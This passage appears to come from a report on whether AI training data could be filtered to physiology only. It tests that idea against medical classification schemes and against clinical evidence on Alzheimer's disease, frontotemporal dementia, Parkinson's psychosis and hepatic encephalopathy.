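Two texts show how the catalogues differ. The first is a study of cultured cells and tau, one of the proteins that build up in Alzheimer's disease. It involves no patients, and its only mental term is the word "dementia" in the introduction. The second is the invented case of the young woman with anti-NMDA-receptor encephalitis who taped over her sockets and accepted a drip after a nurse let her check the seal. A physiology-only filter ought to keep the first text almost whole and cut a good deal of the second.

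Under MeSH, the result is nearly the opposite. An indexer would give the tau study the heading for Alzheimer disease, which is in both the mental and neurological branches, so a filter that deletes anything with a mental heading would delete the study. The case report would get the heading for its form of encephalitis, which is not in the mental branch. Unless the indexer also added a heading for psychosis, the filter would keep the report, including the belief about microphones and the nurse's method of persuasion.

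The developer could use a more lenient rule that deletes an article only if all its headings are solely in the mental branch. This keeps the tau study, but also every other article about dementia, including one that advises carers on when to lie to a patient. MeSH gives no basis for choosing between the two rules, because it lists dementia in both branches to help readers find articles through either one.

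The neurological branch of MeSH also has a group of headings for "neurobehavioral manifestations", which covers signs such as confusion and memory disorders. Someone who deleted only the mental disorders branch would keep many articles about these symptoms, which the broad standard forbids. Deleting the neurobehavioral group too would remove articles on how brain injuries and infections affect patients.

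A filter based on ICD-11 would have to handle records with several codes. For example, the record of an elderly woman who has pneumonia and becomes delirious in hospital would have a code for pneumonia and 6D70 for delirium. Deleting the whole record would also remove the information about her infection, blood tests and drugs. Deleting only the delirium code would leave in the nurses' notes about calming her at night.

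Filtering records by their main code alone doesn't help much. Coding Ahead's *dementia definitions icd 11 codes*, a vendor's guide, reproduces a note that coders should use the code for dementia due to cerebrovascular disease only as a supplement, never in primary tabulation. The main code would then be for a disease of the blood vessels, so the filter would keep the record, including all its descriptions of mental symptoms.

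DSM-5-TR has no neurological branch to keep, so the rule would delete the entire manual. This would also remove some physiology, because the entries for neurocognitive disorders discuss their bodily causes. In one example from the manual's coding instructions, the clinician first lists hepatic encephalopathy, a liver-related condition, and then the delirium due to it. Deleting the manual would have little effect on the rest of the corpus, but a filter that also removed every text that used a DSM-5-TR diagnosis would delete most clinical research on dementia and delirium.

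UMLS looks more promising because its types attach to concepts, which a program can find inside a sentence. It gives dementia the type "Mental or Behavioral Dysfunction" but gives Alzheimer's disease the type "Disease or Syndrome". A token-level filter could mask only terms of the first type, which would leave nearly all of the tau study unmasked. But UMLS defines a mental or behavioural dysfunction by its main manifestation, and the cause can be biological, so the type covers delirium from an infection as well as phobias. The filter would mask "delirium" even in a sentence about what the infection did to the brain.

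The filter would also miss the persuasion in the case report, as any word-by-word rule would, because no semantic type marks it. The developer could not solve the problem by keeping only what UMLS classifies as physiology, because thatZcategory includes mental processes such as thinking and remembering.

All four catalogues label diseases or concepts by topic, while the narrow standard depends on what a passage explains. A paper on Parkinson's disease can be neurological under every catalogue and still include a carer's account of talking her husband out of a delusion. The catalogues would be more useful for finding border disorders that a developer could check separately than for deciding which text about those disorders to remove.

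### Is the division real?

Whether there is a real boundary between two kinds of brain disease has been in dispute for years, so it is unclear whether a better classification would have one to follow. *Time to end the distinction between mental and neurological illnesses* (White, Rickards and Zeman, 2012) called on WHO, which was still drafting ICD-11, to merge the chapters on mental and neurological disorders.

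Five officers of the Royal College of Psychiatrists replied within weeks in *Suggested merger of mental and neurological illnesses is premature* (Bailey, Burn and colleagues, 2012). They accepted that mental illnesses are brain diseases, noting that a psychiatrist had said so more than 150 years earlier, but denied that this was a reason to combine the chapters. Most mental disorders had no clear-cut brain biomarker, they wrote, so doctors had to classify them by signs and symptoms, and psychiatric assessment and treatment differed from neurology as a result. They argued that a classification should serve its users and that a merged one would not yet help either profession. They also noted that ICD-11 lets a diagnosis appear in more than one group while giving it a primary place for statistical purposes.

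The argument from biomarkers is reasonable for depression or schizophrenia. It is weaker for the six border disorders, several of which doctors can tie to an antibody, a protein or a brain recording. The argument from usefulness does apply to them, but a boundary that helps doctors divide their work needn't match any boundary in the brain. WHO abandoned similar boundaries elsewhere in ICD-11. Reed and colleagues explain that ICD-10 put "non-organic" sleep disorders and sexual dysfunctions in the mental chapter and "organic" ones in other chapters. ICD-11 brings both kinds together in two new chapters, one for sleep and one for sexual health.

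Crossley and colleagues (2015) looked for the boundary in brain scans. *Are neurological and psychiatric disorders different?* (David and Nicholson, 2015), an accompanying editorial, describes their meta-analysis, which combined the results of earlier studies that used voxel-based morphometry. This method compares grey matter, the tissue that contains most nerve cell bodies, point by point across the brains of patients and healthy controls. The diagnoses ranged from multiple sclerosis, Huntington's disease and Alzheimer's disease to schizophrenia, anorexia and panic disorder. Crossley and colleagues gave larger studies more weight and compared where the neurological and psychiatric groups had lost grey matter. Because the method covers the whole brain, the original researchers' guesses about where to look didn't determine the result.

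The two groups differed clearly. Changes in the basal ganglia (deep structures involved in movement), the insula and the main sensory and motor networks were more typical of neurological disorders. Changes in the medial prefrontal region, which is involved in self-reflection and understanding other people, were more typical of psychiatric ones. It was harder to explain why an area involved in planning and control fell on the neurological side and parts of the visual cortex fell on the psychiatric side.

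David and Nicholson call the temporal cortex the truly contested area. It contains the hippocampus, which matters for memory and dementia, as well as parts of the emotion system and a common site of the damage that causes epilepsy. So at least two of the border disorders, dementia and epilepsy, affect the region where the scans separate neurology from psychiatry least well. The classification of the insula is also uncertain. Crossley and colleagues placed it on the neurological side, but another meta-analysis, by Goodkind and colleagues, covered only psychiatric diagnoses and found loss of grey matter there across all of them.

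David and Nicholson add that the studies took no account of medication. Antipsychotic drugs may change the volume of some brain structures, including the basal ganglia, so part of the difference between the groups could come from treatment. They also wanted evidence on white matter and the connections between regions.

Even if the difference is entirely real, it gives little support to a filter. Crossley and colleagues took diagnoses that doctors had already classed as neurological or psychiatric and showed that the two groups differ on average, which can't settle where a disputed disorder belongs. David and Nicholson tried a simple rule, that a disorder is neurological if it reliably occurs with a recognisable disease process in the nervous system, and found that it depends on what counts as "reliably" and "recognisable". Schizophrenia is associated with measurable changes in the brain,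 but researchers detect them by comparing groups of patients with controls. Alzheimer's disease is clearly neurological, yet psychiatrists who treat older people routinely see it. They observe that the discussion soon turns to which specialty is responsible for a disorder, as it did in the dispute over dementia.

McHugh and Slavney wrote that psychiatrists focus on complaints that appear in people's thoughts, perceptions, moods and behaviour. This description fits the border disorders better than a division by cause, because it lets a psychiatrist and a neurologist describe the same illness from different sides. But a filter that removed psychiatry in this sense would remove the complaints whatever their cause. The broad standard already requires most of that, so the catalogue would save the developer no work.

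White argued for a merger again in 2026, in a *Lancet* commentary with Nicholson, Stone and other colleagues. According to PPN's *Towards a joint classification of neurological and psychiatric disorders*, a summary from a physicians' network, they propose that the next edition, ICD-12, have one chapter for the nervous system, brain and mind. They argue that neurological diseases can have prominent psychiatric symptoms, that psychiatric disorders can have identifiable biological abnormalities, and that both can have genetic and immune causes. Their examples include autoimmune encephalitis and dementia. They expect a joint chapter to help doctors recognise the mental effects of neurological disease and to encourage neurologists and psychiatrists to work together.

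Bailey and colleagues' objection about biomarkers may still hold for many of the disorders in a joint chapter. WHO's experience with dementia also suggests that psychiatrists would again ask what would happen to their patients and fees. If WHO did adopt the proposal, ICD-12 would have no separate psychiatric chapter for a developer to delete. The developer would have to go through the joint chapter entry by entry and decide what in each one was mental.

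## Can dementia and Parkinson's psychosis be described by their pathology alone?

Among the causes of dementia, Alzheimer's disease is the best candidate for a purely biological description. One influential group of researchers now defines it by its proteins, without reference to memory. A filter that removed every mental word from texts on Alzheimer's would still leave this definition, though it is less clear how much else would be left.

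### Amyloid, tau and the blood test

In Alzheimer's disease, a protein fragment called amyloid beta builds up between nerve cells in clumps called plaques. Tau, a protein inside nerve cells, picks up extra phosphate groups and forms tangles. *Revised criteria for diagnosis and staging of Alzheimer's disease* (Jack, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) describes the typical order of events. Amyloid shows up on scans first, then tau, then loss of brain tissue, and symptoms come last.

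For most of the twentieth century, only an autopsy could confirm a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. A doctor can now inject a weakly radioactive tracer that sticks to amyloid plaques and use a PET scanner to see where it collects. Researchers report the amount of amyloid in Centiloids, a scale on which 0 is typical of healthy young adults and 100 of people with Alzheimer's dementia. Spinal fluid tests give similar information.

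The newest method is a blood test for p-tau217, a fragment of tau with a phosphate group at position 217. Although it is a piece of tau, its level rises at about the time amyloid scans become abnormal, well before tau scans do. Jack and colleagues mention one proposed reason, that nerve cells may release the fragment in reaction to plaques. The accuracy of blood tests for Alzheimer's ranges from about 60% to over 90%, and Jack and colleagues would accept only those that reach at least 90%. In May 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the first blood test for Alzheimer's, which compares p-tau217 with a form of amyloid, for people aged 55 and over who already have signs of the disease.

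Researchers checked these tests against brain tissue. In people who died within a year of an amyloid scan, scans with one tracer detected 96% of the brains with many plaques and gave no false positives. Regulators then approved spinal fluid tests by comparing them with the scans. According to Jack and colleagues, no regulator had used symptoms as the standard for approving an Alzheimer's biomarker. The tests therefore provide the independent way of identifying a biological state that Borsboom and colleagues asked for, and texts about them could lose nearly all their mental vocabulary and still be clear.

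### Can someone have Alzheimer's disease without symptoms?

Jack and colleagues wrote their criteria for the Alzheimer's Association, a US charity. They define Alzheimer's disease as a biological process that begins while people are still well, so an abnormal result on an accurate early test is enough for a diagnosis. They compare it to a slow-growing cancer that screening can find years before the patient feels ill. They also distinguish the disease (the harmful process) from the illness (the signs and symptoms it produces). A physiology-only filter would need almost exactly this distinction to keep text about the disease while removing text about the illness.

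The International Working Group, a panel of dementia specialists, rejected this definition. Dubois, Villain and colleagues (2024), in *Alzheimer Disease as a Clinical-Biological Construct*, require both a positive biomarker and a recognisable pattern of cognitive symptoms. They would describe most healthy people with amyloid as "at risk", much as doctors describe people with high cholesterol. They make an exception for people almost certain to develop symptoms, such as carriers of some rare mutations, and call their condition presymptomatic Alzheimer's disease.

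Dubois and colleagues think the comparison with cancer works for inherited Alzheimer's and for Down syndrome, where symptoms follow the protein changes fairly predictably, but not for ordinary Alzheimer's. They also note that older brains often contain several abnormal proteins at once. As tests for more of these proteins arrive, doctors using the same logic could diagnose two or three brain diseases in a person with normal memory.

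Although their definitions differ, the two groups mostly agree in practice about patients who already have symptoms, and both advise against testing healthy people outside research. Sperling (2026), in *Alzheimer's Disease Begins Years Before Symptoms*, defends the Association's position but accepts that some people with abnormal biomarkers will never become impaired.

The dispute creates a problem for a filter that works on words. *Provider and patient perspectives on the diagnosis and treatment of Alzheimer's disease* notes that writers use "Alzheimer's disease" to mean a set of symptoms, a biological process or both. "Patients with Alzheimer's disease" may therefore mean people with plaques in one article and people who forget appointments in another.

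### How many people with the biomarkers stay well?

Estimates depend heavily on whether researchers count dementia or mild cognitive impairment, a milder condition in which people have measurable difficulties but can still live independently. Dubois and colleagues cite an estimate of the lifetime risk of Alzheimer's dementia for men, and *Biological Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease Based on Amyloid Status* gives comparable figures for women. A later Mayo Clinic study led by Jack followed 5,858 people. HealthDay's *MCI dementia risks up with increasing biological severity of Alzheimer disease* (2025) reports the study's estimates of mild cognitive impairment in carriers of APOE ε4, a common gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's. The last row of the table comes from a p-tau217 study described in Alzheimer Europe's *Results presented at AAIC 2026 show that a blood test may help* (2026).

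| Person without symptoms | Outcome | Period | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 65 with amyloid | Alzheimer's dementia | Lifetime | 21.9% |
| Woman of 65 with amyloid | Alzheimer's dementia | Lifetime | 29.3% |
| Woman of 65 without amyloid | Alzheimer's dementia | Lifetime | 18.7% |
| Woman of 90 with amyloid | Alzheimer's dementia | Lifetime | 8.4% |
| Male ε4 carrier of 75, 5 Centiloids | Mild cognitive impairment | Lifetime | 56.2% |
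| Male ε4 carrier of 75, 100 Centiloids | Mild cognitive impairment | Lifetime | 76.5% |
| Older adult with very high p-tau217 | Any cognitive impairment | Ten years | About 78% |

On these estimates, about seven in ten women and nearly eight in ten men who have amyloid at 65 never develop Alzheimer's dementia. Mild cognitive impairment is much more common and has many causes, which helps explain why the 75-year-old man has a better than even chance of it despite having almost no amyloid.

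Some of these risk estimates may be too low, because a study that loses touch with people who drop out will miss many dementia cases. Mayo Clinic researchers used medical records to track people who left their study and found that they developed dementia at twice the rate of those who stayed.

Tau matters as well as amyloid. *The clinical prognosis of cognitively unimpaired individuals with positive PET biomarkers* (Villeneuve, 2025) describes two studies of healthy people in which half of those with both proteins on their scans became impaired within about three and a half years. Those with amyloid alone did no worse than people with neither. The Mayo researchers, by contrast, found that lifetime risk rose steadily with amyloid. The length of follow-up may partly explain the difference, since amyloid can be present for more than a decade before symptoms.

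Jack and colleagues reply that plaques can be harmful even though many people who have them die of something else first. Their best evidence is Down syndrome, in which people carry an extra copy of the gene for the protein that amyloid comes from. Nearly all of them have the brain changes of Alzheimer's by their mid-forties, when few people die of other causes, and one study estimated their lifetime risk of dementia at 95%. This is good reason to think the plaques are part of a harmful process. But a healthy man of 65 can learn little from it about his own future, and Petersen, one of Jack's co-authors on the Mayo study, compared the study's risk estimates to using cholesterol to predict heart attacks, which is much closer to the Working Group's way of thinking.

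A filter applying the broad standard would remove this whole debate, because dementia and mild cognitive impairment are both mental outcomes. A system trained on the remaining text would learn the Association's definition but not the main objection to it.

Describing dementia by pathology alone would also leave out half of the Alzheimer's Association's staging scheme. Jack and colleagues give each patient a letter from A to D for the biology and a number for the symptoms. Someone with early protein changes and no symptoms is at stage 1A, and someone with widespread tau and mild dementia is at 4D. Symptoms don't always match the biology. Some people stay well despite advanced protein changes, which researchers attribute to "cognitive reserve", and others are badly impaired at stage A because they also have another brain disease. The letters alone wouldn't identify either group.

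Such exceptions can lead to discoveries in biology. *Resistance to autosomal dominant Alzheimer's disease in an APOE3 Christchurch homozygote* (Arboleda-Velasquez et al., 2019) describes a Colombian woman with a mutation that usually causes impairment in a person's forties. She stayed well until her seventies, and she had two copies of a rare APOE variant that may have protected her. Her scans showed a great deal of amyloid and relatively little tau, which is unusual, but the reason to look for a protective gene was that her memory had lasted about thirty years longer than expected.

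### Measuring whether a drug works

Lecanemab is an antibody that helps clear amyloid from the brain. *Lecanemab in Early Alzheimer's Disease* (van Dyck et al., 2023) tested it in 1,795 people who had amyloid and either mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia. Half received an infusion of the drug every two weeks for 18 months, and the other half a placebo.

The main outcome measure was the Clinical Dementia Rating–Sum of Boxes. A clinician interviews the patient and someone who knows the patient well, then rates six areas: memory, orientation, judgement and problem solving, community affairs, home and hobbies, and personal care. Each area is scored from 0 to 3, so the total runs from 0 to 18, and higher is worse. Both groups started at about 3.2. Over the 18 months, the average score rose by 1.66 points on placebo and by 1.21 on lecanemab. Decline was 0.45 points, or 27%, smaller with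 the drug, but specialists disagree about whether patients or their families would notice the difference.

The scan results were far more impressive. Amyloid fell by about 55 Centiloids in people on lecanemab and rose by about 4 in those on placebo. After broad filtering, these results would be the main remaining evidence that the drug worked, and they would make a drug with a modest benefit look almost like a cure.

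Gantenerumab is another antibody against amyloid. Dubois and colleagues note that a high dose cleared about as much amyloid as aducanumab, an antibody the FDA had approved, but had no clinical benefit. A system given only the amyloid levels would have no reason to conclude that gantenerumab had failed.

Other biological measures don't solve the problem, because they can conflict. In *Accelerated Brain Volume Loss Caused by Anti–β-Amyloid Drugs*, Alves, Kalinowski and Ayton (2023) combined results from many trials and found that the ventricles, fluid-filled spaces that expand as the brain shrinks, grew faster in patients on some anti-amyloid antibodies than in patients on placebo. This could be a sign of damage or a harmless effect of removing plaques. The obvious way to find out is to check whether the patients with the largest changes think and function worse.

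Regulators sometimes accept a biomarker provisionally. The FDA first approved lecanemab in January 2023 because it reduced amyloid, which the agency considered reasonably likely to predict a benefit. It granted full approval six months later, after reviewing the clinical ratings. Dubois and colleagues worry that the Association's definition would let future prevention trials use biomarkers as their main outcome. Jack and colleagues see biological diagnosis in trials mainly as a way to choose participants. They would reconsider testing healthy people if trials showed that a drug prevented cognitive decline, so even the leading advocates of a biological definition judge treatments by a mental outcome.

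### When the first symptom is a change of character

Behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia is much harder to describe without mental terms. It often changes a person's character and conduct well before it affects memory. Rascovsky and colleagues (2011), in *Sensitivity of revised diagnostic criteria for the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia*, list six features:

- disinhibition, such as tactless or reckless behaviour
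- apathy
- loss of sympathy or empathy
- repetitive or ritualistic behaviour
- changes in eating, such as bingeing on sweet food
- poor planning on cognitive tests, with memory and spatial skills relatively intact

A patient with any three of these features has "possible" disease. A "probable" diagnosis also requires a decline in everyday functioning and a scan that shows shrinkage or low activity in the frontal or anterior temporal lobes. A "definite" diagnosis requires a known mutation or evidence from brain tissue, but the patient must still have the behavioural features. Under these criteria, someone with the mutation but no symptoms doesn't have the syndrome, whereas the Alzheimer's Association would diagnose Alzheimer's in someone who has amyloid but no symptoms.

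Rascovsky and colleagues tested the criteria on the records of 137 patients whose diagnosis an autopsy had confirmed. Of these, 86% had met the criteria for possible disease and 76% for probable disease, compared with 53% under an older set of criteria. A list made up largely of changes in conduct can therefore identify most patients with a particular kind of brain damage. Because all the patients had the disease, these figures don't show how often the criteria would wrongly include someone with, say, depression.

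Much of the biology of frontotemporal dementia would survive the broad standard. Mutations in three genes account for most inherited cases. Mutations in MAPT alter the protein tau. Mutations in GRN roughly halve the supply of progranulin, a protein that helps cells break down waste. Another protein, TDP-43, then forms clumps. In C9orf72, a stretch of six DNA letters repeats many more times than it should. A filtered corpus could explain how these mutations run in families, which proteins build up and how the damage spreads through the frontal and temporal lobes.

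A description of the pathology alone couldn't explain what the damage does to the person. Suppose two brothers inherit the same C9orf72 mutation, which can cause either frontotemporal dementia or motor neurone disease. One brother's hands grow weak, and the other starts insulting strangers. A filtered text could describe the first brother in full but would have to leave out why anyone took the second to a doctor. It could report that his frontal lobes had shrunk, but this would explain the change in his behaviour only to a reader who knew what had changed.

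Most patients have no known mutation, and for them the loss would be worse. Jessen and Broich note that biomarkers for other dementias are less advanced than those for Alzheimer's. Doctors usually can't tell whether the protein clumps in a living patient without a mutation are tau or TDP-43. They order the scan because of the patient's behaviour.

In October 2025 the biotechnology company Alector announced a result similar to gantenerumab's. Its antibody latozinemab had raised progranulin in people with GRN mutations, as designed, but had not slowed the disease. The trial would look like a success without its clinical measure, a version of the dementia rating used for lecanemab with added ratings for behaviour and language.

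The narrow standard would keep Rascovsky and colleagues' list, since "loss of empathy" and "disinhibition" name symptoms. But these terms depend on social norms more than "memory loss" does, and doctors explain them with examples. A case report might describe a man who asked what was for dinner when his wife cried about her sister's death. The narrow standard would keep this description because it does not explain his behaviour. Yet anyone who understands why the behaviour counts as a symptom also knows how a husband would normally respond. Thousands of such reports would teach a system much about ordinary sympathy by describing its absence. As with delusions, an editor could keep the label and drop the anecdote.

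### What causes Parkinson's psychosis?

Dementia and Parkinson's disease can overlap in one patient. Jack and colleagues discuss a patient with stiff, slow movements and visual hallucinations who also tests positive for an Alzheimer's biomarker. The biomarker alone doesn't show which disease is causing the cognitive symptoms, so the doctor has to weigh the hallucinations as evidence.

Psychosis affects up to 60% of people with Parkinson's, according to *Blinded SAPS-PD Assessment After 10 Weeks of Pimavanserin Treatment for Parkinson's Disease* (Isaacson, Coate and colleagues, 2020), which employees of pimavanserin's manufacturer helped write. Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, and more than one may operate in the same patient.

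One explanation for Parkinson's psychosis involves Lewy bodies, clumps of the protein alpha-synuclein inside nerve cells. In the brainstem, they accompany the loss of dopamine cells that causes Parkinson's movement problems. Autopsy studies have linked visual hallucinations to Lewy bodies in the temporal lobes.

A second proposal concerns how the brain processes vision. Parkinson's can weaken both the signals from the eyes and the brain networks that direct attention. According to this proposal, the brain then relies too heavily on what it expects to see, so a coat on a chair looks like a sitting man. Because the theory explains the hallucination using ideas such as attention and expectation, a filter that removed mental terms would damage the explanation as well as the description of the symptom.

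Serotonin, another chemical messenger, may also contribute. In *Serotonin 2A Receptors and Visual Hallucinations in Parkinson Disease*, Ballanger and colleagues (2010) used PET scans to compare seven patients who had hallucinations with seven who didn't. The hallucinating patients had more binding at serotonin 2A receptors in parts of the brain that process vision. The study was very small, and more binding doesn't prove that the receptors cause hallucinations. The researchers also needed to know who was hallucinating before they could compare the scans, as in Borsboom and colleagues' account.

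Drugs that replace or imitate dopamine can trigger psychosis or make it worse. Doctors often respond by lowering the dose, but this can bring back stiffness and slowness. Many antipsychotic drugs block dopamine and can have the same effect. Psychosis can also occur in patients who have never taken dopamine drugs, so medication can't be the whole cause.

### Diagnosing and treating Parkinson's psychosis

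No laboratory test can confirm Parkinson's psychosis. *Diagnostic criteria for psychosis in Parkinson's disease* (Ravina et al., 2007), the report of a working group from the US national institutes for neurological disorders (NINDS) and mental health (NIMH), proposed the usual criteria. A patient must have at least one of four symptoms: hallucinations, delusions, illusions (misperceptions of real things) or a false sense that someone is present. These must begin after the onset of Parkinson's and recur or continue for at least a month. Doctors must also rule out other explanations, such as delirium or schizophrenia.

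A filter applying the broad standard would remove all four symptoms. The remaining text would require a patient to have Parkinson's disease and, for at least a month, something unspecified that delirium and schizophrenia do not explain. The filter might also have to remove the words "delirium" and "schizophrenia".

In 2024 two groups of researchers proposed biological schemes for Parkinson's. Neither scheme has a biomarker for psychosis or gives it a stage of its own, so people with and without hallucinations can have the same biological results. Simuni and colleagues, in *A biological definition of neuronal α-synuclein disease*, start from a test for abnormal alpha-synuclein and a scan for lost dopamine function, then define the later stages by how far symptoms interfere with daily life. Höglinger and colleagues, in *A biological classification of Parkinson's disease*, sort patients by alpha-synuclein,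 signs of nerve cell loss and genes.

The main drug trial, reported in *Pimavanserin for patients with Parkinson's disease psychosis* (Cummings and colleagues, 2014), measured psychosis by interview. It tested pimavanserin, a drug that acts on serotonin 2A receptors and doesn't block dopamine. According to a later analysis of the same trial, *Pimavanserin for Parkinson's Disease psychosis*, patients had to have had symptoms for at least a month that were severe enough to need an antipsychotic, and they had to score at least 21 out of 30 on a short cognitive test. The researchers randomly assigned 199 patients to pimavanserin or placebo for six weeks.

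Their main outcome measure was the SAPS-PD, a shortened version of a scale designed for schizophrenia. It has nine items on hallucinations and delusions, each scored from 0 to 5, for a total of 0 to 45. Higher scores mean more severe psychosis. The review *Pimavanserin* reports that scores improved by 5.79 points on the drug and 2.73 on placebo. The difference of 3.06 points was statistically significant (p = 0.001), and another review with the same main title gives an effect size of 0.50, about half a standard deviation. The drug didn't make movement worse.

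Patients on placebo improved nearly half as much as those on pimavanserin, so the result depends on a fairly small difference between two sets of interviews. In 50 patients with cognitive impairment the difference was larger, at 5.71 points, but the researchers chose this subgroup after the trial ended, which makes the finding less reliable. The evidence from other trials is mixed. *Antipsychotic Medications in Parkinson's Disease Psychosis* (2026), a systematic review, includes an earlier trial of pimavanserin in 60 patients that found no significant benefit on its main measure. *Pimavanserin and Parkinson's Disease Psychosis* lists eight registered trials of the drug for this condition, only four of them with complete published results.

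Mental terms also appear among the side effects. For the 2014 trial, the systematic review lists hallucinations as an adverse event in seven people on pimavanserin and four on placebo, and confusion in six and three. These numbers are too small to show that the drug caused either. But a safety report that left out hallucinations and confusion would be incomplete, and a system trained on it wouldn't learn to check for them in a larger trial.

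No biological measurement could have replaced the SAPS-PD. A scan might show that pimavanserin had reached its receptors, but not whether the patient's hallucinations and delusions had eased.

### What survives under each standard

The table applies the broad and narrow standards to the three disorders.

| Disorder | Broad standard | Narrow standard |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | Keeps the proteins, genes, scans, blood test and a biological definition. Loses the clinical stages, the risk of dementia and the main result of the lecanemab trial. | Keeps nearly everything, including the clinical ratings. Loses explanations of why patients acted as they did and advice on managing them. |
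| Behavioural-variant frontotemporal dementia | Keeps the genes, proteins and pattern of shrinkage. Loses the diagnostic criteria and the usual way of finding patients who have no known mutation. | Keeps the criteria and trial results. Case reports may still teach a system how people normally treat each other. |
| Parkinson's psychosis | Keeps Lewy bodies, receptors and drug chemistry. Loses what distinguishes these patients from others with Parkinson's. | Keeps the criteria, the SAPS-PD and the pimavanserin result. Loses explanations of conduct based on a patient's delusions. |

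Several SAPS-PD items name the content of a delusion, such as persecution or jealousy. The amended narrow standard, which allows a delusion's content or the resulting action but not both, would keep these items because the scale doesn't record what the patient did in response. A case report about a man who believed his wife was unfaithful and followed her to work would have to omit either the belief or the action.

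The narrow standard would also remove part of the pimavanserin trial's method. Patients received brief psychosocial therapy during the two weeks before treatment began. A filtered report could mention this therapy, but it would omit instructions for calming a frightened patient or responding to a delusion, because those would count as knowledge of influence. A system trained on the filtered text could learn how well the drug worked after the therapy, but not how to repeat the therapy in another trial.

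## Can delirium and hepatic encephalopathy be described by body chemistry alone?

Unlike Parkinson's psychosis, hepatic encephalopathy is closely linked to ammonia, which most hospital laboratories can measure. Researchers have studied ammonia's effects on the brain for more than a century, and a textbook could explain most of their findings without mental terms. Hepatic encephalopathy therefore seems like one of the easier border disorders for a physiology-only filter. Delirium seems harder because it has dozens of causes and no characteristic chemical.

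### How a failing liver affects the brain

Gut bacteria release ammonia as they break down protein and urea, and cells in the gut wall make more of it. Blood from the gut flows to the liver, where cells near its point of entry turn most of the ammonia into urea, which leaves the body mainly in urine. Cells further along catch what is left by attaching it to an amino acid:

glutamate + ammonia → glutamine

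In cirrhosis (severe scarring of the liver), many of these cells die and some blood bypasses the liver, so more ammonia reaches the rest of the body. Muscles can remove some of it through the same reaction, so patients who have lost muscle are less protected.

Ballester, Bloom and Rose (2026), in *The Pros & Cons of Measuring Plasma Ammonia*, explain how ammonia gets into cells. About 2% of the ammonia in blood is a dissolved gas that diffuses through cell membranes. The other 98% is electrically charged and resembles potassium closely enough to pass through potassium channels, which disturbs the voltage across the membrane. In the brain, astrocytes do most of the ammonia removal. These cells support the nerve cells and contain the enzyme for the reaction above. Glutamine builds up inside them, draws in water and makes them swell.

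The review *Lessons on brain edema in HE* calls this account "perhaps too simplistic" because other brain cells, faulty energy production and inflammation also contribute. Inflammation elsewhere in the body may make the same level of ammonia more toxic, according to *Ammonia in Liver Disease* (Milovanovic, Tomovic and colleagues, 2026). As brain cells malfunction, the brain's electrical rhythms slow down, which doctors can see on an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording from electrodes on the scalp.

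A filter applying the broad standard would keep almost all of this explanation but remove some of the evidence for it. In 1893, researchers operated on dogs so that blood from the gut bypassed the liver. Within six weeks the dogs became irritable and aggressive, lost their coordination, and had convulsions or fell into comas, and eating meat made them worse. The evidence on inflammation also depends on psychometric tests, which measure mental abilities. *Pathogenesis of Hepatic Encephalopathy* describes work by Shawcross and colleagues in which patients with cirrhosis did worse on these tests while they had inflammation than after it cleared. Without the scores, a text could still show that these patients had both ammonia and inflammation in their blood, but not that the inflammation made the ammonia more harmful.

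### The West Haven grades

Doctors grade hepatic encephalopathy with the West Haven criteria, also known as the Conn score.

| Grade | What the doctor finds |
|---|---|
| 0 | No change in personality or behaviour |
| 1 | Slightly reduced awareness, euphoria or anxiety, a short attention span, or difficulty with adding and subtracting |
| 2 | Lethargy, confusion about the date or time, a clear change of personality, or inappropriate behaviour |
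| 3 | Extreme sleepiness with some response to stimuli, confusion, severe disorientation, or bizarre behaviour |
| 4 | Coma |

Grade 1 consists only of changes in awareness, mood, attention and arithmetic, so a filter using the broad standard would remove all of it. Only grade 4 would remain mostly intact. For grades 3 and 4, the European Association for the Study of the Liver (EASL) recommends adding the Glasgow Coma Scale, which scores eye opening, speech and movement. Even that scale lowers the speech score of a patient who is confused about where they are.

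Many patients also have asterixis, a flapping tremor that appears when they stretch out their arms and bend back their wrists. Any physiology-only filter would keep descriptions of the tremor, but the tremor doesn't determine the grade of hepatic encephalopathy.

Doctors often disagree about grade 1 hepatic encephalopathy. *EASL Clinical Practice Guidelines on the management of hepatic encephalopathy* (2022) calls grade 1 "vague and operator-dependent" and counts the condition as overt only from grade 2. A supporter of the broad standard might reasonably ask why doctors don't replace the description with a laboratory value.

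### Does ammonia track the grade?

Ammonia levels are only loosely related to the grade of hepatic encephalopathy. EASL says that levels correlate with severity, while *Pathophysiology and management of liver cirrhosis* says that no direct correlation has emerged. The American College of Gastroenterology published its *ACG Clinical Guideline* in March 2026, and a summary by Awad, in *Hepatic Encephalopathy*, describes the correlation as low. These statements can be reconciled, because a weak trend across hundreds of patients can be real and still be of little use in assessing any one of them. EASL adds that people with no symptoms, or even no liver disease, can have high ammonia, and that the level can stay high after a patient has recovered.

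According to the cirrhosis review, a venous ammonia level above 55 micromoles per litre has a sensitivity of 47% and a specificity of 78.3% for hepatic encephalopathy. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test detects, like a classifier's recall, and specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it correctly clears. Among 100 patients with hepatic encephalopathy and 100 without, the test would flag 47 of the first group and about 22 of the second. A clenched fist, a tight tourniquet or a delay in getting the sample to the laboratory can also falsely raise the reading.

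A normal ammonia level is more informative than a high one, because it calls the diagnosis of hepatic encephalopathy into question. EASL recommends measuring ammonia in patients with both liver disease and delirium for this reason. Ballester and colleagues describe a French study of 530 patients admitted with worsening cirrhosis, in which 33% of those with overt encephalopathy didn't have high ammonia. (*The role of ammonia in chronic liver disease* puts the figure at 31%.) These patients were taking more medicines and had more infections, so something other than the liver may have caused their confusion. Specialists still disagree about whether such cases count as hepatic encephalopathy. If they don't, high ammonia is part of what defines the disease, and chemistry can separate it from other kinds of confusion, but only after someone has noticed that the patient is confused.

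The American guideline, as listed by Guideline Central (2026), suggests against diagnosing the mildest cases of hepatic encephalopathy from ammonia alone. Milovanovic and colleagues conclude that the ammonia level does not confirm the condition or determine its grade.

Ammonia levels are more useful for forecasting. In a European study of 754 outpatients with cirrhosis, they predicted liver-related hospital admissions and deaths more accurately than MELD, a standard score of liver disease severity. A system trained on broadly filtered text could learn this, since admission and death aren't mental terms. It could then identify which patients were at high risk, but not which of them were already too confused to drive.

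### Tests with pencil and paper

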